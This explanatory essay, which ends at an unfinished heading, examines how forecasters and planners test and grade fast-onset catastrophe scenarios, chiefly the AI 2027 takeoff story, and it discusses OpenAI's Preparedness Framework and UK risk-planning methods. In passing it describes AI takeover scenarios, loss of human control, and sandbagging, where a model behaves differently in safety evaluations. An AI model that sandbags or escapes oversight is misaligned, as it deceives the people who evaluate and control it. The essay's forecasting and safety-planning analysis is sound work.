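# How forecasters test fast-onset catastrophe scenarios against later evidence

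## What is a fast-onset catastrophe scenario, and what would count as testing one?

A fast-onset catastrophe is a disaster that causes serious harm within days, months or at most a year or two of the first clear sign of the threat. A scenario for one is a detailed, dated story of how it could unfold. The United States military uses such scenarios to simulate a war over Taiwan, and health ministries use similar ones for new strains of influenza. Researchers who study artificial intelligence now write them too. Their scenarios usually involve a feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough to do AI research, that research produces better AI systems, and the cycle shortens until the systems are far more capable than the people who run them. The period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it is usually called takeoff.

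The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. The story has two endings, "race" and "slowdown".

### Date, speed and warning time

People who argue about such scenarios often confuse three quantities. The start date is when the dangerous process begins. The speed is the time from that start to serious harm. The warning time is how long responders have between the first sign clear enough to act on and the harm. Suppose a virus infects its first person on 1 November, a health ministry notices an odd cluster of cases on 1 February, and hospitals overflow on 1 March. The speed is four months and the warning time is four weeks. Better surveillance would lengthen the warning time without slowing the virus, and the same virus starting a year later would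 be just as fast.

In *AI 2027* the process starts with a "superhuman coder". Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define this as AI that lets a company, using 5% of its computing budget, run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer. In the race ending, superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows nine months later. Separately from the story, the two forecasters estimated how long each step would take if the coder arrived in March 2027.

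| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Separate forecast: median (80% interval) | Median time to the next milestone with humans alone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | assumed | 4 years (but a 15% chance of no gap) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 times |
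| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 times |

The last two columns show the mechanism. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need for each step without AI help and with a fixed stock of hardware, then ran a simulation in which the AI speed-up rises from one milestone's value to the next. A step that needs nineteen years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times the normal pace and four weeks at 250 times. Going by the simulation's medians, it takes about four months. In a December 2025 disclaimer, the forecasters warn that the inputs rest heavily on intuition.

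This arithmetic doesn't depend on the year being 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) forecasts the start date separately. If the coder arrived in 2031 and superintelligence nine months after it, the scenario would have the date wrong but the speed right. The scenario would be wrong about speed if the coder arrived on schedule in March 2027 and years of slow progress followed. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-writers, explains why sceptics expect slow progress. They think that shortages of computing power will hold back research, that factory construction and regulation will hold back the economy, and that takeoff will therefore stretch over decades.

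Some parts of the speed forecast are much easier to refute than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher a median of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 0.95. Four forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years and an upper figure of 2.1. If a superhuman coder appeared in March 2027 and no superhuman researcher followed by the end of 2029, the delay would exceed both upper figures. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs past 2100, so almost no delay that people alive today could observe would fall outside it.

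Forecasters move the start date and the speed separately, sometimes in opposite directions. In January 2026, Eli Lifland put full automation of coding about a year and a half later than his group's model did, and expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records both adjustments.

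A later start can still be evidence about the speed of takeoff, though this depends more on the reason for the delay than on its length. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved its forecast of full coding automation back by three to five years, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. The same kind of speed-up drives the takeoff, so lowering the estimate for the early years gives some reason to lower it for the later ones. A delay caused by a chip shortage would not give that reason.

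Warning time is the quantity that policy depends on, and the hardest of the three to determine from a scenario. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask whether rapid improvement would be "observable in time to respond". They distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it affects society. The *Timelines Forecast* counts from when the leading company builds a superhuman coder internally. If that company kept the coder secret for the first five of the nine months, outsiders would have four months of warning.

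On the gradual view of takeoff, even a nine-month takeoff could also follow years of warning signs, because AI would speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and each stage would be visible. Some defenders of this view define it by how fast the economy doubles.

Warning time is useful only until the point of no return, after which no response helps, and that point may come before the harm. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter commentary from November 2026, Zvi considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass that point during 2027. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. That claim is about when a takeover might happen, and it leaves open how much of the interval would contain signs clear enough to act on.

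Slow-onset accounts describe catastrophe without a decisive moment. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which the philosopher Toby Ord takes as the standard case, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller social harms from AI build up until they cross a critical threshold. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose influence over their economy, culture and government without any single transformative advance in AI. A critique of both accounts, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), describes the result as a drift that becomes effectively irreversible as institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Warning time in these accounts runs to years, but there may be no clear first sign because each year looks much like the one before. Evidence against a nine-month takeoff therefore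 does not make slow harm less likely.

### A scenario is not a forecast

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", while a scenario describes a sequence of events, such as "rain starts at three, leaves block the drain, and the cellar floods by six". Each added detail makes a scenario easier to plan around but less likely to happen exactly as described. If a scenario has six steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all six happen is about 26%. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that they depict "one of many possible futures", but they also say that their goal is predictive accuracy. It is therefore fair to judge their scenario on its details, as long as one wrong detail isn't treated as refuting the whole.

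The year in the title caused more confusion than anything else in the scenario. It was the group's modal date, the single most likely year. The median date, by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, usually falls later for open-ended questions. For example, a forecaster might give 25% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spread the remaining half thinly over the decades after that. She could consistently name 2027 as her modal year and the end of 2029 as her median.

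At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the old modal year, the single most likely one, with the new medians and reported a large shift to later dates. The AI Futures Project rightly objected. Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030, a shift of two to three years.

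His median has nonetheless shifted, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, before it began to drift later. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. By that term they now mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi puts the probability of the same event at somewhat under 50%. Because these dates move so much, a test of the date alone would give a different verdict every year.

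### Why the final event cannot be the test

Forecasters could test a scenario by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens, but if it does, they would learn the result too late to use it, and there may be no survivors to record it.

If the predicted date passes without a catastrophe, the evidence against the forecast is ambiguous. A forecaster who gave the event a 20% chance thought it probably wouldn't happen, so one year without it barely counts against her. Many of these forecasts also apply only if stated conditions hold. The *Timelines Forecast* assumes no slowdown by governments or companies, no major war or pandemic, and no serious supply chain disruption. If the leading companies paused, such a forecast would no longer apply, but it wouldn't have been refuted. A warning can also lead a government to prevent the harm, and the outcome then looks the same as after a false alarm.

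Forecasts of one-time events are also hard to check statistically. Forecasters earn trust through calibration, which means that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance actually happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, the arrival of AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred. A good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over. Even on such questions, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general questions, both underestimated progress in the predictions of AI benchmark scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023.

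### What can stand in for the event

Four kinds of evidence can take its place, and each can mislead in a different way: intermediate predictions, observations that rival hypotheses predict differently, measurements of the mechanism, and the record of similar warnings.

When a scenario covers several years, readers can grade its claims about the early years before they know how it ends. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put quantitative progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Such grading requires predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a forecast that lacked them. The AI company Anthropic had said that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. The post had to define the term precisely before disputing the prediction, which it gave about a 6% chance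 of coming true. It added that predictions from the company about what should happen along the way would have helped.

An early prediction that comes true is weak evidence for a scenario if people who reject the scenario would have predicted the same thing. *AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but struggle to win many users, and plenty of people who expected no catastrophe would have predicted that too. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the chance that AI's contribution to research speed doubles next year is 60% under a sudden-takeoff account and 20% under a gradual one. If the doubling happens, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a reader who had given the sudden account a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) should raise that to about 43% (odds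 of 3 to 4). A new benchmark record that was likely under both accounts has a ratio near 1 and should barely change her estimate. Many observations cited as confirming or refuting fast-onset scenarios also have ratios near 1.

Measuring the mechanism means finding out whether the feedback loop is running now and how strongly. Uplift is how much faster or more productive people become by using AI. A programmer who uses it to finish a ten-hour job in four hours has an uplift of 2.5. Uplift on one task can be much larger than the speed-up of AI progress as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, and conclude that algorithmic progress would go only about 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and argue over what the results mean. For example, if coding fills 80% of the working week and AI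 makes it instant, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 5.

A takeoff scenario requires AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI's own contribution speeds up overall AI progress compared with the historical rate. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of an estimate of roughly this quantity at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

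Two other measures track what AI can do. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the system runs. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds on half the tasks that take a professional two hours. METR found that this figure doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic has its own version. Indexes are useful because a single test becomes poor at distinguishing models once their scores bunch together near the top. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, and later models clustered in the high 80s.

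Both yardsticks can rise steadily without any feedback loop, since companies also keep buying more computing power. It is also unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds coding uplift as a yardstick, on the ground that the uplift at full automation is much less uncertain. Companies keep the best data on the mechanism, such as productivity figures and logs of code changes, internal, and Sarma and colleagues note that those companies have reasons to play up AI's contribution.

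The remaining evidence comes from past warnings. A forecaster picks a reference class, the set of past cases whose rate of success or failure will guide judgment of the new one, and asks how often such warnings came true. If she picks the class after seeing which answer it gives, she can justify discounting the new warning by almost any amount. She may also want a hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet, to judge how surprising a run of years without the event should be. Predictions of when AI will arrive have a poor record. An analysis of 95 predictions by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. But most of these were informal guesses about a start date, so they are little help in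 judging forecasts of speed, and they don't show whether a warning that comes with a measured mechanism should be discounted as much.

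## How do planners choose which fast-onset scenarios to prepare for?

Planners must commit money and staff before anyone knows which warnings are sound. Sarma and colleagues advise them to stop arguing over exact probabilities and to pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those for which nobody has prepared. They compare these to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which officials should plan for fully even if they think them unlikely. This advice leaves open how to tell a plausible scenario from a far-fetched one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a checklist. The British government picks one severe version of each hazard to plan for. Kokotajlo's group wrote a story by asking at each point what would happen next.

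### Screening by criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five tests for a "tracked" risk, meaning one that the company measures with each major release and prepares safeguards for in advance. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, the feedback loop at the centre of *AI 2027*, pass the tests. The table applies the tests to self-improvement, using OpenAI's stated reasons and thresholds.

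| Test | What it requires | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from the AI capability to severe harm | AI speeds up AI research until new dangers appear faster than overseers can find and fix them |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for harm | Time between model generations compared with 2024, or tests of whether a model outperforms human research scientists |
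| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | People lose control of the AI system |
| Net new | An outcome out of reach, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | The tools of 2021 could not automate AI research |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | OpenAI judges the risk "potentially irremediable" |

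The severity row has the weakest support. OpenAI describes the consequences of rapid acceleration as hard to predict, so the case for thousands of deaths depends on oversight failing and the system then doing great damage. The other two tracked risks could cause deaths much more directly.

The last test is broader than a test of speed because it contains an "or". An attack that cuts the power to hospitals passes because it harms people at once. A published recipe for a new pathogen might harm nobody for a year, but it would also pass because no one could withdraw it. In both cases, a response after the event comes too late.

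OpenAI includes the speed of progress in its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The threshold is met if an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or if a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and that pace is sustained for several months. In either case, the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The second sign would come late in a fast takeoff because the pace must last for several months. In *AI 2027*, five months separate the superhuman coder from the superhuman researcher. If the fivefold pace began with the coder and OpenAI needed four months to confirm it, one month would remain before the superhuman researcher.

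None of the five tests includes a probability. A risk counts as plausible if someone can trace a pathway to it, however unlikely each step is. Measurability is a much stricter filter. OpenAI puts five other dangers, including autonomous replication and help with nuclear weapons, into "research categories" because it can't yet measure them rigorously or because they threaten the safeguards against other risks without directly causing severe harm. Another research category is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety evaluations than in real use. A model that sandbagged well would make the measurements for the tracked categories unreliable. OpenAI proposes to work around the sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

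The tests seem to be unchanged, although OpenAI has announced a rewrite of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The most concrete changes in that report are to how OpenAI monitors its models, not which risks it tracks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to its newest model and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

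### The reasonable worst case

British planners use a probability threshold, though a very low one. The government keeps an internal National Security Risk Assessment and bases its public National Risk Register on it. To be included, an event must be a credible possibility within two years, according to a methodology document in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). This generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For deliberate attacks, planners can instead rely on credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability, and that the country is vulnerable.

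Once a risk is on the list, experts from departments, universities and industry help to describe it as a reasonable worst case. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines this as the worst plausible manifestation of the risk, after assessors have discounted highly unlikely variations. In 2015 the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* used a milder phrase, a "challenging manifestation" of the scenario. The drafters make the flood deeper or the virus deadlier until the next increase would seem far-fetched. No formula determines that point, so two conscientious panels could easily choose different ones.

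Assessors then estimate the chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period, and score its impact in seven categories. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* gives a pandemic the top impact score of 5, coastal flooding a 4 and an earthquake a 1. The likelihood covers only the scenario, not every event of that type. Suppose the chance of some pandemic within five years is 10%, and one pandemic in five is as bad as the scenario. The register should then show 2%, and a reader who takes this for the chance of any pandemic will underestimate that chance fivefold.

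Readers also make the opposite mistake of treating a planning scenario as a prediction. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies the same method to health threats over five years, warns that its scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely. In July 2009, British newspapers reported a worst-case planning figure of 65,000 influenza deaths as though officials expected it.

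A sudden AI takeover fits this system awkwardly. Even a hundredth of the probabilities that the AI Futures Project gives would be far above 1 in 100,000, so whether it qualifies depends on whether a forecasting model and expert judgment count as evidence. The rule for attacks doesn't settle this, because it refers to perpetrators and intent, terms that suit human attackers better than software. The register is also limited to "acute" risks. Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025) reproduces an answer to Parliament in which the minister Dan Jarvis described these as discrete events that need an emergency response and are likely within two to five years. Officials consider chronic risks and longer trends separately. An AI takeoff would begin as a trend and could end as an emergency. If officials treated it as a trend, departments might not draw up an emergency plan for it.

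The main criticism of the method came from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In its first report, published in July 2024, the Inquiry concluded that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It told the government to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and to assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. It also wanted assessments to cover prevention, the combined effects of several emergencies, long-term risks and the people most vulnerable to each. The 2017 risk register had allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from an emerging infectious disease. Neither scenario covered a new disease that spread as widely as influenza, as Covid-19 did.

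Using a single worst case can also hide differences in speed. Suppose one virus could kill 500,000 people over a year and another could kill 50,000 in six weeks. Planners would put the first in the register because its death toll is higher, and they might then assume they will have months to make a vaccine. That plan would fail against the second virus, which would kill a tenth as many people but would do so before a vaccine was ready.

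The UK government prepares partly for consequences rather than causes. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains that many risks lead to the same problems, such as disruption to essential services, so national stockpiles and expert response teams are useful whatever the cause. This is sensible for power cuts and overwhelmed hospitals, but it would help much less with an AI takeoff if the point of no return came before any visible disruption.

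### Writing the future one period at a time

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time rather than choosing a scenario from a list of hazards. They started with the period up to the middle of 2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it all again. They report that they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They first finished the race ending, in which AI takes over, and later added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

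Writing a scenario in chronological order helps keep it consistent, because each event has to follow from the state of the world just before it, but the finished path may not be the most likely one. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of keeping its new model secret and a 40% chance of releasing it. If it keeps the model secret, three continuations are equally likely, so each has a 20% chance overall. If it releases the model, one continuation is 90% likely, which gives that path a 36% chance overall. A writer who always picks the more likely next step will choose secrecy and end up on a 20% path. Starting over reduces this problem, because the writers know where their early choices lead.

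The group describes the scenario as its best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like, and it chose the date accordingly. A writer who can name only one year and wants the best chance of being exactly right should name her modal year, even if her median is later. The median can be later because the possible delays have no upper limit. Progress could take five or thirty years longer than expected, but it could hardly have come more than a year or two sooner. Planners have their own reason to study the earlier date, since it leaves them the least time, but they shouldn't budget as though it were the central forecast.

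In the last stage of writing, Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the group's text to make it engaging. This probably attracted many of the scenario's readers, but how convincing the story feels also depends partly on how well he writes.

### How an assumed speed enters a plan

Planners preparing for a fast-onset scenario need an estimate of its speed, and they usually borrow one. For example, *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines the kind of pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed, in which the United States and China would stop developing more capable AI in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Gan uses the same group's assumption that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

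In the model, capability F rises from 0 at the first of those milestones to 1 at the second, at a rate of

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the total stock of computing power, x is the share of it that goes to research, and ε is one half, so a laboratory has to quadruple its research computing to double its speed. The term φ(F) is the help that AI gives to its own development, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff. Progress therefore speeds up, with the first half of the capability range taking about 15 months and the second half about 3. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half. Under the same formula, doubling the takeoff to 36 months lengthens the second half only to about 4 months, so it adds little time at the most dangerous stage.

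The 18 months then matter for how long a pause could hold. Each country worries that the other will secretly carry on. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a rival that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of compliance, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years, 5.7 months.

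Inspectors have to be likely enough to find a secret programme within that window that starting one isn't worth the gamble. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating without an answer and 1.0 for an open race. Deterrence then requires a monitoring effort of at least

ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

expected findings a month if someone cheats, where w is the window in months. Each unit of monitoring costs 27 on the same scale, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet when the window is 6.9 months long, and the window shrinks to that length in month 18.9 of the pause.

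Gan repeats the main results with a takeoff of 36 months.

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Last month in which both countries would accept the agreement | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Months needed to catch up after two years of pause | 5.74 | 5.80 |
| Chance of catastrophe if both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Chance after a 24-month pause by both | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Chance after a 36-month pause by both | 2.3% | 10.3% |
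| Chance after the best pause by the leader alone | 29% | 49% |

The speed of takeoff therefore seems not to matter when negotiating the length of a treaty, though it greatly affects estimates of the remaining danger. The treaty result follows partly from Gan's assumptions. Gan uses the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in both versions, and those two numbers largely determine the date. If a slower takeoff also changed how quickly a rival could catch up, the date would change.

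Thirty-six months is also a modest stress test. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Other assumptions matter more than doubling the length of the takeoff. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement fails in month 10.9. The catastrophe figures assume that the first country to finish its takeoff also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by defensive action. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause by both countries is 79% instead of about 7%. Gan presents all these figures as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. The exercise is more useful for showing planners which borrowed numbers they most need to check.

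### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability but makes it seem more believable. Suppose a reader thinks each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones happen. By her own estimates, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance, but she may think it likely because she finds every step convincing.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named the conjunction fallacy, described a test of it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group's probabilities were about three times as high on average,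 although a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving it a cause.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored political experts' predictions for two decades, found a related problem with scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he describes experiments on the futures of Canada and Japan. Specialists gave probabilities for a set of outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. After working through detailed scenarios of how the outcomes could come about, they raised their probabilities for many of them, and the totals rose well above 100%. The experts he calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big theory. Presumably the foxes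 found it easier to imagine how each scenario might come true.

Planners can correct for this with simple arithmetic. Suppose an official starts with 50%, 30% and 20% for three possible outcomes, and after a day of scenario exercises gives 60%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 150%. Dividing each number by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. The official may have learned something about the third outcome, but far less than the jump from 20% to 40% suggested. Someone who has read only one scenario can't make this correction, because she never writes down the probabilities of the alternatives. Most readers of *AI 2027* are in this position. Its two endings help little, since both start from roughly the same premises about how fast AI improves.

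Critics can misuse the same arithmetic by treating the chance of one path as the chance of the outcome. The 33% covers only this path. If three other paths lead to the same catastrophe and each has a 10% chance, the total is 63%. A sceptic who multiplies out the steps of *AI 2027* and gets a tiny probability has shown only that the story is unlikely to happen exactly as told, which Kokotajlo and his co-writers would concede.

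Kokotajlo and colleagues defend so much detail mainly on the grounds that it makes disagreement easier to pin down. They argue that concrete predictions, together with public objections, make it possible to work out years later who was right. They have also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In the five-step example, a critic who accepts four of the steps at 80% but gives the remaining one only 10% gets about 4% for the whole story, against the writer's 33%. The entire gap comes from that one step, so if it is the claim that AI can speed up research despite a shortage of computing power, the two of them know what to measure next.

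A planner can use the same steps to decide when to change her plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long timeline.

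## How can a scenario be graded before it has run its course?

By the end of 2025, readers could compare nine months of *AI 2027* with what had happened, though its takeoff was still a year away. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its writers, published such a comparison for the AI Futures Project in February 2026. Their method is to write a detailed, dated account of how they expect the future to go, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it or heading somewhere else entirely. If events are following it, they estimate how fast, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

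### The pace multiplier

The graders express speed as a pace multiplier. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as in the scenario. For a single prediction, the pace is the time the scenario allows for a change divided by the time the change took. OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion six months later, in October. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after two or three months, so the pace for this prediction is between a third and a half.

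For the numerical predictions as a whole, the graders put the pace at roughly 0.65. They turn this into dates with a simple division:

real months = scenario months / pace

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes up the year 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 0.65 times that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after April 2025, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

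The graders then moved their takeoff forecast later still, because they expect companies to add computing power and researchers more slowly in the coming years than in 2025. They set their forecasting model to place the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029 without this slowdown, and adding the slowdown moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI could help design better chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

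Dividing the scenario's timeline by a single multiplier delays the takeoff and stretches it from 12 months to about 18. The evidence from 2025 supports the delay much better than the stretching. A data centre finished behind schedule in 2025 is little reason to think that a superhuman coder, once it exists, will take 50% longer to improve itself. Kokotajlo didn't apply the multiplier to the takeoff in his own forecast. In February his median for full coding automation was 2029, later than the adjusted start, but he expected the takeoff to last about one year, not two.

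The division also assumes that reality will keep falling further behind. At a pace of 0.65, nine months of reality cover about six months of the scenario, so at the end of 2025 reality was about three months behind. The takeoff would begin in April 2027 if the lag stayed at three months, or in December 2027 if it kept growing at the same rate. Nine months of data can hardly distinguish between these two cases.

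### The grades for 2025

| Quantity | Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Growth mostly as predicted, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
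| AI's uplift to software research | A rise during 2025 | A rise from a lower starting point than the writers had assumed | Behind |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Two versions of the trajectory | – | 0.66 or 1.04 |

Several of these grades depend on decisions that a different grader could reasonably have made differently.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the writers made their prediction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 then raised it to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) grades the same prediction much more favorably. It reports 80% for Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, and describes this as remarkably close to the target. The higher scores apparently come from letting a model make several attempts and submit the best one. The writers specified only the benchmark and a percentage,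 so graders can use either score.

For computing power, the uncertain item is the size of the largest single training run. The graders' best guess is that no company had clearly used more computing power in one run than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they are very unsure because companies reveal so little about training.

The grade for uplift is the hardest to interpret because the forecasters now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed at the time. Suppose they had put uplift at 1.2 in April 2025 and predicted 1.4 by December, but now think it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. The rise is as large as they predicted, but the original path reaches 1.25 after only a quarter of the period, so the pace is 0.25. With their real estimates the pace was 0.17, which some readers could easily take to mean that uplift was growing at a sixth of the expected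 rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters acknowledge that uplift is indeed behind schedule, but also that "pace" is an awkward way to describe it.

The grade for the time horizon depends on which line counts as the prediction. The pace was 0.66 when measured against the line in the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. It was 1.04 when measured against a central trajectory from the April 2025 forecasting model, one that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. The 0.66 figure is the right one for judging what the group published, and 1.04 is the right one for judging its model, because the mistake was in drawing the graph.

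### How the averaging changes the answer

The graders averaged within each category of prediction and then across the categories, which gives a total of 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The next table applies the same division to each figure.

| Pace | Origin | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
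| 1.00 | The scenario as written | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | The graders' headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58 | Lowest average over categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |

The choice of average can therefore move the start of the takeoff by eleven months, without any disagreement about what happened in 2025.

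The graders had a good reason for averaging by category: 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and those tend to come true or fail together. If n predictions have a correlation of r between each pair, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent predictions. Seven predictions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Counting each of them separately would let one fact, that companies built data centres roughly as expected, supply almost half of the grade. The graders add that they are mostly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and that measures of capability show this directly.

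Averaging by category only partly solves the problem, because the categories are related too. For example, a company with fast-growing revenue will usually have a higher valuation, and better coding systems help with both benchmarks and research. The effective number of observations behind the 0.65 is therefore probably small.

### How the grade has changed since

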